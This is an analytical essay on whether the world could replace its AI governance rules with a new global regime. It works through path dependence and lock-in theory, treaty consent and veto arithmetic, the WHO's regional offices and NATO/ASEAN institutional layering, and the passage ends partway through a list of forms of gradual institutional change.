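# Can the world restart its technology rules? Path dependence and the governance of AI

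## What a global reset of technology rules would mean

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through a mixture of national and regional laws, export controls, technical standards and international declarations, and most of the international measures are not binding. People disagree about whether the world could set this mixture aside and agree on new rules. Some want rules for the whole world, or at least for the countries that build the most capable systems. The columnist Martin Wolf (2026), in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, argued that an AI disarmament pact between the United States and China would make everyone feel more secure. In September 2026 leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. The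 signatories wanted mandatory testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) before release, and they asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The Hague Insider reported in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) that the United States and China were not part of the initiative.

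Others think the time for such plans has passed or never came. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible rules in the European Union (EU), China and the US states as lasting, and as something companies must learn to navigate. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) objected in *Global AI governance* that ambitious new international bodies for AI fit badly with present geopolitics and with institutions that are slow to adapt. Sceptics often argue from history that countries made their choices about technology long ago, built laws, industries and habits on them, and can no longer start again.

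Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "start again" means.

### Four tests for a reset

A global reset means that most major states replace most of their existing rules for a technology with one newly agreed set within a few years. This definition contains three tests, on scope, replacement and speed. A fourth test concerns existing companies and products.

A global reset has to cover the whole world, or close to it. AI governance is far from that now. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred others were party to none. Wolf's pact between two countries would be too narrow to count as a global reset. It might still do much of what its supporters want, since Roberts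 and colleagues think that agreement between China, the EU and the United States could be enough to reduce the main risks.

The new rules also have to replace the old ones, which is a large task because most of the law that governs AI is not specifically about AI. Chesterman observes that AI mostly speeds up or changes activities that existing law already covers. Maritime law long defined a ship as a manned vessel, and many states make it an offence to leave a car unattended, so legislators have to amend these laws before autonomous ships and cars can operate. For bias and safety, he thinks it is enough to ensure that existing human rights norms and product liability law apply. He rejects the idea that AI calls for a complete overhaul of regulation, which a reset would involve.

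A global reset also differs from gradual change in its speed. A country that rewrites its rules one by one over thirty years may end up with an entirely new set, and hardly anyone denies that this happens. The dispute is about doing it everywhere within a few years. The EU's AI Act, a single law in one legal order that left most other law in place, took three years from the European Commission's proposal in 2021 to its adoption.

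Finally, a reset allows no exemption for incumbents. Legislators often exempt products or firms that already exist when a new rule takes effect, a practice called grandfathering. In AI, a small number of firms control most of the computing power, cloud services and model development at the frontier, so rules that exempted existing models and data centres would leave the distribution of power roughly as it is.

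Most proposals for governing AI fail at least one of these tests, usually the one on replacement. Some would reform existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, expected that governments would more often have to extend the mandates of existing institutions, though some functions might need entirely new ones. Other proposals would add a treaty to existing law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes audits for developers above a set threshold of computing power, and an international network of AI safety institutes that could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call likewise asked states to "build on existing international mechanisms".

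A halt to a technology differs from a reset of its rules because it can be very strict and still displace almost no existing law. In 2013 a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons. If states had agreed, they would have stopped a whole class of weapons and left the rest of the laws of war as they were. Conversely, states could replace all their AI laws with a single permissive code, which would be a reset but would restrain nobody. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating strictness and newness as the same thing.

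### Path dependence, lock-in and critical junctures

The sceptics' historical argument rests on path dependence. The economic historian Douglas Puffert calls an outcome path dependent when it depends on the path of earlier outcomes and not simply on current conditions. His introductory example is railway gauge, the width of the track. George Stephenson kept the gauge he knew from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and over half of the world's railway routes still use it, although engineers have usually preferred a broader one.

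Social scientists use "path dependence" in two senses, and Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complained that they often fail to say which they mean. In the broad sense, which he takes from the historian William Sewell, it means only that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. An organisation with 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if it used to have 100% than if it used to have 10%. This sense does not imply that a course is hard to leave. The past may even push people in the opposite direction, as when a failure under old rules turns the public against those rules.

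The narrow sense of path dependence comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who wrote that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". Pierson adopts this sense and ties it to increasing returns, a feedback in which an option becomes more attractive as more people use it. Each step along a path then makes another step in the same direction more likely and makes the path harder to leave.

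From here on, "path dependence" refers to the narrow sense, the only one that can support the case against a reset. The broad sense applies to nearly everything, including successful revolutions. Even in the narrow sense, path dependence makes changing course harder but not impossible. Levi compares the process to climbing a tree. The climber tends to follow the branch she began on, but she can clamber across to another, and has to if her branch dies.

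Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which leaving the current course has become very unlikely. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a work on the environmental risks of AI, defines it more strictly, as a past choice that puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people who can foresee a better arrangement and can coordinate will usually move to it if the gain exceeds the cost of moving, so an old standard that looks inferior may not be worth replacing. Puffert replies that foresight is often poor when a technology is new, so people can settle on the worse option before they know it is worse. This debate is about markets, but laws can also persist without being locked in. An old rule may survive because it works tolerably or because nobody has seriously tried to remove it.

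A critical juncture is a short period in which the usual constraints loosen and choices have lasting effects. Pierson describes political development as long periods of reinforcement separated by these junctures. Anyone who proposes a reset implicitly assumes that a juncture is under way or that a crisis will create one.

### What it means to call a reset unrealistic

"Unrealistic" can mean impossible, unlikely, or unwelcome to the people in charge. To separate these meanings, the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, proposed one test that gives a yes or a no and another that gives a degree. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, decide the yes-or-no test by ruling out whatever conflicts with them. Soft constraints make an outcome less likely without ruling it out. A hostile legislature is a soft constraint, but the difficulty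 of recalling every copy of a model that anyone can download might come close to a hard one.

*Understanding Political Feasibility*, a companion paper by Lawford-Smith, expresses both tests as conditional probabilities. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action A such that P(O | A) > 0. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that makes O most likely. She adds that the outcome must be reasonably stable, so a treaty that states sign and abandon within the year would not count. Political feasibility is thus the likelihood that actors who seriously try for a measure will get it adopted and keep it in place.

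She lists entrenched political institutions among the soft constraints, along with economic and cultural ones. If that is right, path dependence can make a reset less likely, perhaps very unlikely, but not impossible. Feasibility also changes over time. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but can enrol in a class now and speak it later. Reformers can likewise weaken a soft constraint until it no longer limits them.

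The philosopher David Wiens objects that the soft constraints have hard limits behind them, because people have limited money, motivation and political effort and cannot do everything at once. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, answers that some institutional limits can be hard while many others remain soft, and that feasibility depends on the resources of the particular agent, not those of the whole world. His answer seems right for a single reform in a single country, but Wiens's objection has more force for a global reset. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, points out that several actions can each be feasible without being feasible together. For example, if ten governments each had an independent 80% chance of replacing their rules once they tried, all ten would succeed about 11% of the time. Real governments watch each other, so the true figure could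 be higher if one adoption encourages the next, or lower if one refusal gives the rest an excuse.

Lawford-Smith argues that feasibility depends on who is acting, and that an agent's own unwillingness does not count as a constraint on it. For the governments behind the September 2026 call, American reluctance is a soft constraint, though a heavy one, but for the American government it is a decision. Writers on AI governance tend to blur this distinction. In a review of Matthijs Maas's 600-page study of global AI governance, Chesterman reports finding the word "we" more than 400 times. He objects that it hides the differences between states, international institutions and companies, which hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them for a common end.

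### The argument in steps

"Strong AI governance" means binding international rules, with verification and enforcement, that can limit or stop the development of frontier AI. The historical case against it follows.

1. Early rules for a technology create interests and investments, and the people who hold them defend the rules.
2. International rules are harder still to replace than national ones.
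3. Shocks such as wars and disasters seldom clear the ground for new rules.
4. So a clean worldwide restart is unrealistic.
5. So strong AI governance is unrealistic.

Premise 1 has a well-known precedent. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that people have the most freedom of choice when a technique is new, before equipment, investment and habit fix their first decisions. Winner was writing about technologies, so the premise also needs an explanation of why rules should behave the same way. Even then, it can only be a tendency, since the US government adopted controls on the export of certain model weights in January 2025 and the next administration declined to enforce the rule that contained them.

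Roberts and colleagues give some reasons for premise 2: decolonisation brought many more states into international negotiations, old institutions failed to adapt, and newer ones overlap with them. On premise 3, Chesterman holds that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, while the British think tank Chatham House (2026) concluded from its case studies that governance arising from a crisis works best when it draws on existing institutions. These views are compatible, and together they suggest that a crisis may be necessary for large change yet not produce a fresh start.

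If all three premises hold, a restart is improbable, and "unrealistic" in step 4 can mean only that. Improbable measures are sometimes worth attempting, as Lawford-Smith says of outcomes that would be very good if they came about. People who expect a catastrophe from frontier AI will count preventing it as one of those outcomes.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is weaker because it assumes, without stating it, that strong AI governance requires a restart. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 supports this. The treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, with its threshold and its power to pause development, would be strong governance if states adopted and enforced it, and nearly all existing law could stay in force beside it. A defender of the argument might reply that some current laws stand in the way. For example, trade-secret rules might bar the inspections needed for verification. That would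 be a reason to amend those rules, but such amendments would amount to a reset only if there were a great many conflicts like this across most of the law that touches AI.

None of this makes strong governance likely, since there are ways to reach step 5 without step 4. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, considers preventive international agreements "nearly impossible", for reasons that have little to do with old rules. The United States needs little from other countries on AI, verification would expose secrets that both great powers guard, and governments' priorities will shift faster than diplomats can negotiate. These are claims about present interests and timing, which differ from path dependence. If the interests changed while the inherited rules stayed the same, and agreement then came easily, the rules would not have been the main obstacle.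 Leicht's example is the naval arms race after the First World War, which went on until 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need of more ships. Interests in AI can change too. By October 2026, when Chesterman wrote, worries about cybersecurity had led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, though on a voluntary basis.

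## How early choices become costly to reverse

The historical case against a reset begins with the claim that early rules create interests and investments, and that people with a stake in those rules then defend them. Economists, who often explain this feedback with an urn of coloured balls, worked it out for technologies before political scientists applied it to laws.

### The urn model

A Pólya urn is a mathematical model that starts with one red ball and one black ball in an urn. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Pierson uses the model to show why early events can matter much more than later ones.

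If the first draw is red, the red share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance of drawing red next time. In an urn that already holds 50 red and 50 black balls, one more red ball raises the share only to 51/101, or about 50.5%. A red first draw also raises the chance that red holds a majority in the long run from 50% to 75%, while a red draw from the urn of 100 raises it to about 54%.

The red share eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere. After two draws, the probability of having added two red balls is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability of two black balls is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after any number of draws, every possible number of added red balls is equally likely. The process has no tendency to widen or narrow a lead. With r red balls among N, the expected red share after the next draw is (r + r/N)/(N + 1) = r/N, the same as before.

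Early draws in a Pólya urn have a lasting effect on the mix of colours, but neither colour takes over. An urn that settles at 60% red keeps gaining black balls for ever. Lock-in to a single option requires stronger feedback. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, study markets in which each new customer picks an option with a probability proportional to F(k), where k is the number of people who already chose it. A common assumption is F(k) = k^β, and β = 1 gives the ordinary Pólya urn.

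Suppose one option has two customers and its rival has one. With β = 2, the leader attracts the next customer with probability 4/5, more than its current share of 2/3, so its lead tends to grow. With β = 1/2, the probability is about 0.59, less than its current share, so its lead tends to shrink. In the long run, any β above 1 gives one option all but a finite number of the customers. Chance helps decide which option wins, and the winner can be the less attractive one. If β is between 0 and 1 and the options are otherwise alike, they end up with equal shares regardless of how many customers each had at the start. The general condition for one option to take over is that the sum of 1/F(k) over all k is finite for at least one option.

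Premise 1 therefore holds only if support for a rule builds on itself strongly enough to shut out alternatives. It is not enough that rules gain supporters as they age. Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede that researchers can barely measure such feedback in real systems. It is probably harder to measure in law than in markets. The urn model also differs from lawmaking because balls are never removed from the urn, whereas legislatures do repeal laws.

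### Arthur's four properties

Arthur built a model in which one technology takes over in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of his 1989 article. Puffert gives a numerical version in which two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers. At first, half the buyers get a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for later buyers. The buyers arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology that offers them more value at that moment.

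At first everyone chooses their natural favourite, so each buyer is equally likely to adopt A or B, and the gap between them changes at random. Once one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, the benefit of its wider use outweighs the difference of 2 in taste, and both types of buyer choose it from then on. Reaching that point takes more than 400 buyers on average.

The model has four properties that Arthur considers typical of increasing returns, including unpredictability and inflexibility. It is unpredictable because an observer who knows every payoff can tell that one technology will win, and can calculate the odds, but cannot tell which it will be. It is inflexible because a subsidy that works early can fail once one technology's lead has grown. When A leads by 25, a subsidy of 1 for B is enough to win back the buyers who naturally prefer B. When A leads by 100, those buyers get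 a payoff 8 higher from A than from B, so the same subsidy is too small to win them back.

Small events also have lasting effects. If payoffs did not rise with use, the order in which buyers arrived would average out and each technology would get half the market, but here the order decides the winner. Finally, the outcome may be inefficient. To illustrate this, Puffert changes the payoffs and makes them the same for all buyers. A offers 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B offers 4 and gains 3. Every buyer picks A. After 90 adoptions A offers 19, but B would have offered 31 after the same number. In the first version of the model, though, neither technology is better for everybody, so neither outcome is an obvious mistake.

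*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applies these ideas to light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water and, according to Cowan, have a reputation for being inferior. The US Navy adopted and developed them early for submarines, which gave them a large head start when a civilian market appeared. Other technologies behave differently. Arthur notes that hydroelectric power gets more expensive as good dam sites run out, and that two rival kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

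Path dependence applies to a rule only if the rule itself generates increasing returns. Pierson, drawing on Arthur, lists four sources of these returns: high set-up costs, learning, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about which option will last. The economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions have all four. A vehicle-emissions rule, for example, might have them all. Test laboratories are expensive, engineers learn the test procedure, foreign suppliers design parts to meet the rule, and manufacturers who expect it to survive plan their next engines around it. North thought the feedback was strongest among interdependent institutions that had developed together, which would make it especially hard to replace most of a country's rules at once.

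### Why politics is especially prone

Pierson argues that politics produces this feedback even more readily than markets do, partly because political change needs collective action. A dissatisfied employee can look for another job alone, but somebody who dislikes a law needs allies to change it, and each of them is tempted to let the others do the work. EU law, for example, requires new phones to have a USB-C charging port. A manufacturer that invented a better connector could not drop the port until the EU amended the law, and if it paid for a lobbying campaign, its rivals would share the benefit.

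Organised groups have an advantage because they have already done the work of setting up. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (0.5% for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above their threshold for at least five decades.

Politics also involves many institutions. People acquire skills and business relationships that suit the existing rules, and further rules build on those. In nuclear power, for example, US regulators wrote their general design criteria with water-cooled plants in mind, so developers of other designs had to work out with the regulator how the criteria applied to them. Companies with light-water reactors already had staff, suppliers and safety analyses that fitted the criteria.

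A third reason is that people with authority can use it to gain more. For much of the twentieth century, the Bell System, which dominated American telephony, wrote conditions of service that barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its network, and the federal regulator allowed them. The conditions protected revenue that Bell could spend defending its position. The regulator still struck them down in 1968, in a case about a device that connected mobile radios to telephone lines.

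Pierson also calls politics "a far, far murkier environment" than the economy, because it has nothing like prices from which people can tell that something is going wrong. Since 2009, EU law has required websites to get consent before storing most cookies, the small files that can track a visitor. It is much harder to measure how much tracking the rule has prevented than to count the consent banners. If it has prevented little, the cause could be the law itself, weak enforcement or the way companies design the banners. People tend to interpret such unclear evidence to fit what they already believe, so a mistaken rule can survive for a long time.

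Pierson thinks mistakes are also harder to correct in politics. Politicians face the drawbacks of a change now, while the benefits may arrive under their successors. He cites David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 dismissed the idea of fixing Social Security's long-term finances because he saw no point in spending political capital on someone else's problem in 2010. Lawmakers also deliberately make rules hard to change because they expect their rivals to hold power one day.

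This is good reason to expect many rules to persist, but it does not show how often technology rules do. Skocpol's figures concern associations, and more than half of her 58 had fallen below the 1% mark by the time she wrote. Pierson accepts that ordinary policies are easier to change than constitutions. Feedback can also work against a rule, because the people who bear its costs may organise too.

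Governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system, which he considers a modest case because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to do it together. Even there the change remained incomplete, and British road signs still give distances in miles.

### Three degrees of path dependence

A choice that is hard to reverse was not necessarily a mistake. In the 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis complain that other economists conflate the two. To separate them, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate each with the contest between the VHS and Beta formats for home video recorders.

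In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects and is costly to leave, but the result is as good as any other. VHS's win over Beta would be an example if the two formats were equally good and VHS won by luck. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. For example, buyers might have chosen VHS before anyone realised how much Beta would improve. Liebowitz and Margolis call such outcomes "regrettable and costly to change", but not inefficient, since people did the best they could with what they knew.

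Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error. People knew that another option was better, or could have found out, and some feasible arrangement would have got them there, but they did not take it. Perhaps most buyers preferred Beta and none of them realised that the others did too. Or perhaps everyone would gain from switching today, even after paying for it, and each person is waiting for the rest. (These are hypothetical versions of the story. In their account of what actually happened, VHS was not the worse format.)

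Liebowitz and Margolis believe that third-degree cases are rare, because people have a reason to fix an error when they can profit from doing so. In the example where A offers 19 and B would have offered 31, a company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first buyers and raise the price later. This works only if the owner can foresee the later payoffs and afford the early losses.

### The QWERTY dispute

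The standard example of a bad choice that lasted is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made famous the account that QWERTY won largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that offices had bought. The Dvorak keyboard appeared in the 1930s but failed to displace QWERTY, despite tests that seemed to show it was much better. David repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak would recover the cost within ten days of starting. If that were true, and employers knew it, staying with QWERTY would be a third-degree error, meaning an inefficient outcome that people could feasibly have corrected.

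Liebowitz and Margolis criticized the tests that seemed to show a large advantage for the Dvorak keyboard. According to Puffert, they showed that this evidence was dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6% at most. They said less about how QWERTY won, and never addressed David's point about the typing schools.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, go further and deny that QWERTY was either inferior or an accident. On the first commercial typewriters, metal bars carrying the letters hung in a circular basket, and neighbouring bars jammed if a typist struck them one after the other. The inventor, Christopher Latham Sholes, arranged the letters so that those on neighbouring bars rarely appeared next to each other in English words. Kay had tested this on the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. Pairs of letters likely to jam occurred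 146 times with QWERTY and would have occurred 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout on the same machine.

Galbraith and Kay also describe an attempt to change the standard by government decision. A 1944 US Navy study found enormous gains from the Dvorak keyboard, but its inventor, Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, had conducted the study himself. The Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury blocked the purchase. The government later commissioned a new test when considering whether to switch its own typists, and the 1956 report advised against the change. Galbraith and Kay call this test carefully controlled, though it involved only 20 typists and they criticise other keyboard studies for small samples.

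Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY is not a case of path dependence at all, which goes beyond their evidence. The jamming figures show that Sholes solved the problem he had in the 1870s, but later typewriters and computers kept the layout even though they have no basket of that kind. Galbraith and Kay suggest that it lasted because it also suits modern typing, since common letter combinations often use alternate hands, but they checked only ten frequent pairs and five frequent triplets of letters. They also point out that hardly anyone gives up QWERTY, even though anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with software. This is better evidence, but software removes only the cost of new equipment. Users would still have to retrain, and would be slower on other people's keyboards.

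David had already answered part of this objection in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). He explains that a choice can be a "historical accident" without being random or irrational, as long as whoever made it had reasons unrelated to the consequences that matter to later observers. Sholes's concern with jamming fits that description well. To establish path dependence, David says, a historian must show that several stable paths were open and that one was chosen for such unrelated reasons. To show that the market failed, the historian also needs evidence that the feedback stopped prices from guiding people to the better path.

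David also objects to a test that sceptics often propose, which is whether a company with 3,000 typists would find it profitable to switch. He considers the test circular because it assumes that private profit would correct a market error, which is the point in dispute. He thinks sceptics are as obliged to show that the losses are small as he is to show that they are large.

The sceptics seem to be right about the facts on keyboards, since nobody has convincingly shown that Dvorak is good enough to justify retraining. But David's more modest claim still holds. A layout designed for one machine became the standard for quite different ones, partly because typists would have had to relearn. That makes QWERTY a plausible case of first- or perhaps second-degree path dependence, but a poor example of an avoidable error.

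### From keyboards to laws

Bad rules should survive more easily than bad products, because the main reason Liebowitz and Margolis give for optimism does not apply well to law. The owner of a better video format can advertise it, discount it and profit when it wins, but nobody owns a better liability law or can sell it below cost to the first few countries. Pierson argues that Liebowitz and Margolis take for granted the institutions, such as property rights and patents, that make far-sighted investment pay. Legal systems do compete to some extent, because companies can move and governments copy each other, but a citizen who dislikes a rule usually cannot choose another.

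Liebowitz and Margolis's critique is still a useful warning to reformers to compare an old rule with an alternative that people could actually reach, and to include the cost of getting there. They themselves mention that the costs of changing institutions may prevent an improvement even after experience has revealed a better option, and they treat this as second-degree path dependence.

It is hard to decide which costs to include. If every obstacle counts as a cost, any rule that survives looks efficient by definition, and David complained of much the same circularity. Some obstacles also differ in kind from the expense of retraining typists. If a company blocks a reform because it would lose a protected market, other people might have gained from its loss. The company's power then keeps in place a rule that society as a whole might be better off without.

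States' reluctance to change their rules alone is a weak argument against a reset, because they might all benefit from changing together. Imagine ten states with different rules for the same technology. Each would pay 5 to replace its rules and gain 1 for every other state that adopted the same new ones. A state that moved alone would lose 5, so none wants to go first. If all ten moved together, each would gain 9 and pay 5, leaving it better off by 4. But if replacement cost 12, each would lose 3 even if all ten moved, and they would be right to keep their old rules.

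If the cost is 5 and a treaty is within reach, the states are making a third-degree error. Supporters of a reset could welcome that diagnosis, since a feasible arrangement would by definition correct the error. Sceptics have a stronger case if the cost is 12. First-degree path dependence is enough for their argument when switching costs are high, so they don't need to claim that the existing rules are bad or that anyone chose them foolishly.

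A "high" cost here means one that is high compared with the gain. If the new rules were worth 2 instead of 1 for each state that shared them, all ten would profit from moving together even at a cost of 12. The cost also has to fall on actors who can refuse the change. It varies from rule to rule: replacing a recent rule that companies have built factories and trained staff around may cost more than replacing a much older one that hardly anyone relies on.

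## Why international rules are seldom replaced, and how they change instead

A parliamentary majority can usually repeal a national law even if the people who benefit from it object. But almost every government can refuse a new international rule for itself, and some can block it for everyone. Premise 2 of the case against a reset is that this makes international rules harder to replace than national ones.

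### The arithmetic of consent

Treaty law is based on the consent of states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codified that law in 1969, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it. If 90 of a treaty's 100 parties accept a new text, it applies among those 90, and the old text still governs their relations with the other 10.

Some treaties set the terms for their own amendment. An amendment to the United Nations Charter binds every member once two-thirds of them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. In 1965 an amendment enlarged the Council from 11 members to 15. Removing the permanent members' veto would require all five of them to consent.

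A veto player is an actor whose consent is needed for a change. If a change needs the consent of 20 veto players, and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With five veto players the chance is 77%, and with 50 it is 8%.

These figures are for governments that decide independently. If all 20 governments have the same worries and always decide the same way, the chance of agreement is 95%. But if negotiators can satisfy any 19 governments only by shifting the burden onto the twentieth, one government always refuses and the change never happens, even though each government may still be 95% likely to agree.

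Bargaining also changes the odds for each government, because the winners can compensate the losers. Suppose 19 states would each gain 2 from a new rule and one would lose 10. If the 19 each pay the loser 1, it ends up 9 ahead and everyone is better off. But a state with a veto can demand more than it would lose. If all 20 insisted on a net gain of 2, they would need 40 in total, but the rule produces a net gain of only 28.

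Governments can agree in advance to make treaties easier to amend. Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and they failed to come into force. The 1974 convention reversed the default for most technical rules, so that an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. The number of veto players therefore depends partly on how a treaty is designed, though states must first agree to the design.

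### The World Health Organization's regional offices

Inside international organisations, reformers often win consent by giving authority to those whose agreement they need, which can make the next reform harder. *The path-dependent design of international organizations* (Hanrieder, 2014) traces this process at the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN health agency. The WHO has six regional organisations, whose autonomy is unique in the UN system. Aid agencies and UN inspectors complained that the regions absorbed scarce resources and barely worked with headquarters or each other, but the regions kept gaining power.

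The pattern began with the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which had served most American states since 1902. Its members made up 20 of the 51 delegations at the WHO's founding conference in 1946, and they prevented the conference from dissolving the bureau. The founders settled for a promise to integrate it "in due course", and made all other regional offices subordinate to headquarters.

The WHO's constitution then needed 26 ratifications, which took nearly two years instead of the expected few months. The bureau advised its members to hold off ratifying and raised money to make itself too big to absorb. The WHO's negotiators reluctantly accepted an agreement that left the bureau independent. The other regions followed the bureau's example and began choosing their own directors, although the constitution gives that power to the WHO's Executive Board, in agreement with the region.

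Halfdan Mahler, the director-general from 1973 to 1988, wanted to shift resources from expensive hospitals to basic community care. He needed the regional directors to carry this out, but they did not owe their jobs to him. To win them over, he let them spend their budgets without central oversight and appoint almost all their own staff. The regions kept these powers and did little about the reform, as Mahler publicly complained in 1987.

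That year the American and Guyanese members of the Executive Board proposed that the director-general nominate regional directors. The United States was the largest contributor to the budget, but the board could not agree. Proposals from New Zealand, Australia and Ireland had failed in the 1950s and 1960s. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Norwegian prime minister who led the WHO from 1998 to 2003, replaced nearly all the senior staff at headquarters and tried to bring regional budgets into a single plan, but the regional offices hardly cooperated.

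The early proposals on appointments failed because many poorer states relied on the regional offices for aid. In 1950, for example, the regions' allocations rose by 20%, all of it to meet requests from countries. The difficulty of amending a treaty does not explain these failures, because the proposals would only have applied the constitution as written.

Hanrieder argues that the WHO's early arrangements created most members' interest in strong regions. If members had simply liked strong regions independently of those arrangements, that would be a present interest and not path dependence. The Food and Agriculture Organization supports her argument, since it has a similar membership but gives its regional offices less autonomy. But she calls the WHO an extreme case, and notes that no coalition of major powers ever threatened to leave unless the WHO centralised. The United States did leave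 in January 2026, but it left alone and mainly over other complaints.

The WHO also changed a good deal in other ways. Under Brundtland it produced a treaty on tobacco control and gained a larger role in tracking disease outbreaks. Governments still gave the organisation new tasks despite the regions' hold on budgets and appointments.

### Building next to the old institution

Governments that dislike an institution often keep it and create another alongside it. Hofmann and Yeo (2023), in *Historical institutionalism and institutional design*, compared how this happened with security institutions in Europe and Asia. They call the organisation that members turn to first on a subject the focal organisation. Members would lose by leaving it, so dissatisfied ones tend to add new bodies instead. How quickly they can do so depends on whether the focal organisation's commitments are binding.

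In Europe the focal organisation is NATO, whose members have binding commitments to each other. France proposed closer political and defence cooperation among European governments in 1960, and West Germany and Italy tried to bring defence into the European Community in 1981. In the 1990s EU governments debated a security organisation of their own at Maastricht and again at Amsterdam. These attempts failed largely because several governments feared that new duties would conflict with their duties to NATO.

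A bargain in 1998 ended the deadlock. Britain accepted the word "autonomous" in a joint declaration with France, and France accepted a clause affirming their obligations in NATO. The EU's common defence policy followed, after more than a decade of negotiation.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), founded in 1967, worked by consensus and without binding commitments. Asian governments added a regional forum in 1994, a grouping with China, Japan and South Korea in 1997, and the East Asia Summit in 2005. Some governments had expected the summit to absorb the 1997 grouping, but governments could not agree on who should belong, so they kept both.

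Europe and Asia differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot prove much by itself, but Hofmann and Yeo offer a useful check within Asia. Military alliances there are formal treaties between the United States and individual countries, and attempts to build a multilateral alliance on top of them did badly. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization remained weak and disbanded in 1977. ASEAN also created new bodies more slowly after it adopted a formal charter in 2008.

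ASEAN's informal design may be a result of its members' preferences more than a cause of what came later, since governments that dislike binding commitments would choose an informal organisation and then informal additions to it. By 2008 there may also have been few gaps left to fill. The comparison is better evidence that central organisations survive. When NATO lost its main adversary at the end of the Cold War, its members gave it new tasks before they created anything alongside it.

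Since most international measures on AI are not binding, Hofmann and Yeo's theory would predict that new bodies multiply quickly, as they did in Asia.

### Leaving, ignoring and going around

A state has the right to refuse a new rule, but other states need not wait for it to agree. Under the same assumption of independent 95% chances, allowing the agreement among 20 states to start with any 18 of them would raise the probability of success from 36% to about 92%. However, the two missing states might be the ones that matter most.

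Powerful states can also overcome vetoes by leaving an agreement. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995, the United States and the European Community joined it and withdrew from the 1947 trade agreement it replaced. Countries that stayed in the old agreement would have lost their guaranteed trade terms with the two largest markets, so most accepted the whole new package. Nobody made a similar threat at the WHO.

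A small group of governments can also preserve a rule when another government uses its veto to disable it. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. The EU, China and others then set up their own appeals arrangement, which did not require American consent.

Some states break or ignore a rule while its text stays in force. A government that would otherwise have demanded a replacement may then see no need for one. A rule's long survival on paper is therefore weak evidence that it still constrains anyone.

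These options limit what premise 2 can show. Replacing a rule for everybody is hard, but a determined group can often make new rules for itself. Whether that is enough depends on the subject. An appeals arrangement is useful to whoever joins it, whereas a limit on a dangerous technology may achieve little if a leading producer does not join.

### Four ways in which rules change gradually

If governments seldom replace institutions outright, change has to come in other ways. The political scientists Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described several patterns of gradual change. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, build on that work and distinguish four:

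- Displacement removes old rules and puts new ones in their place. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as when market institutions in China gradually took over from state-controlled ones.
- Layering adds new rules on top of old ones that stay in force. European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private schemes alongside them.
- Drift occurs when the world changes, the rule does not, and its effect changes as a result. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party strengthened its hold on power partly by failing to give growing cities more seats in parliament.
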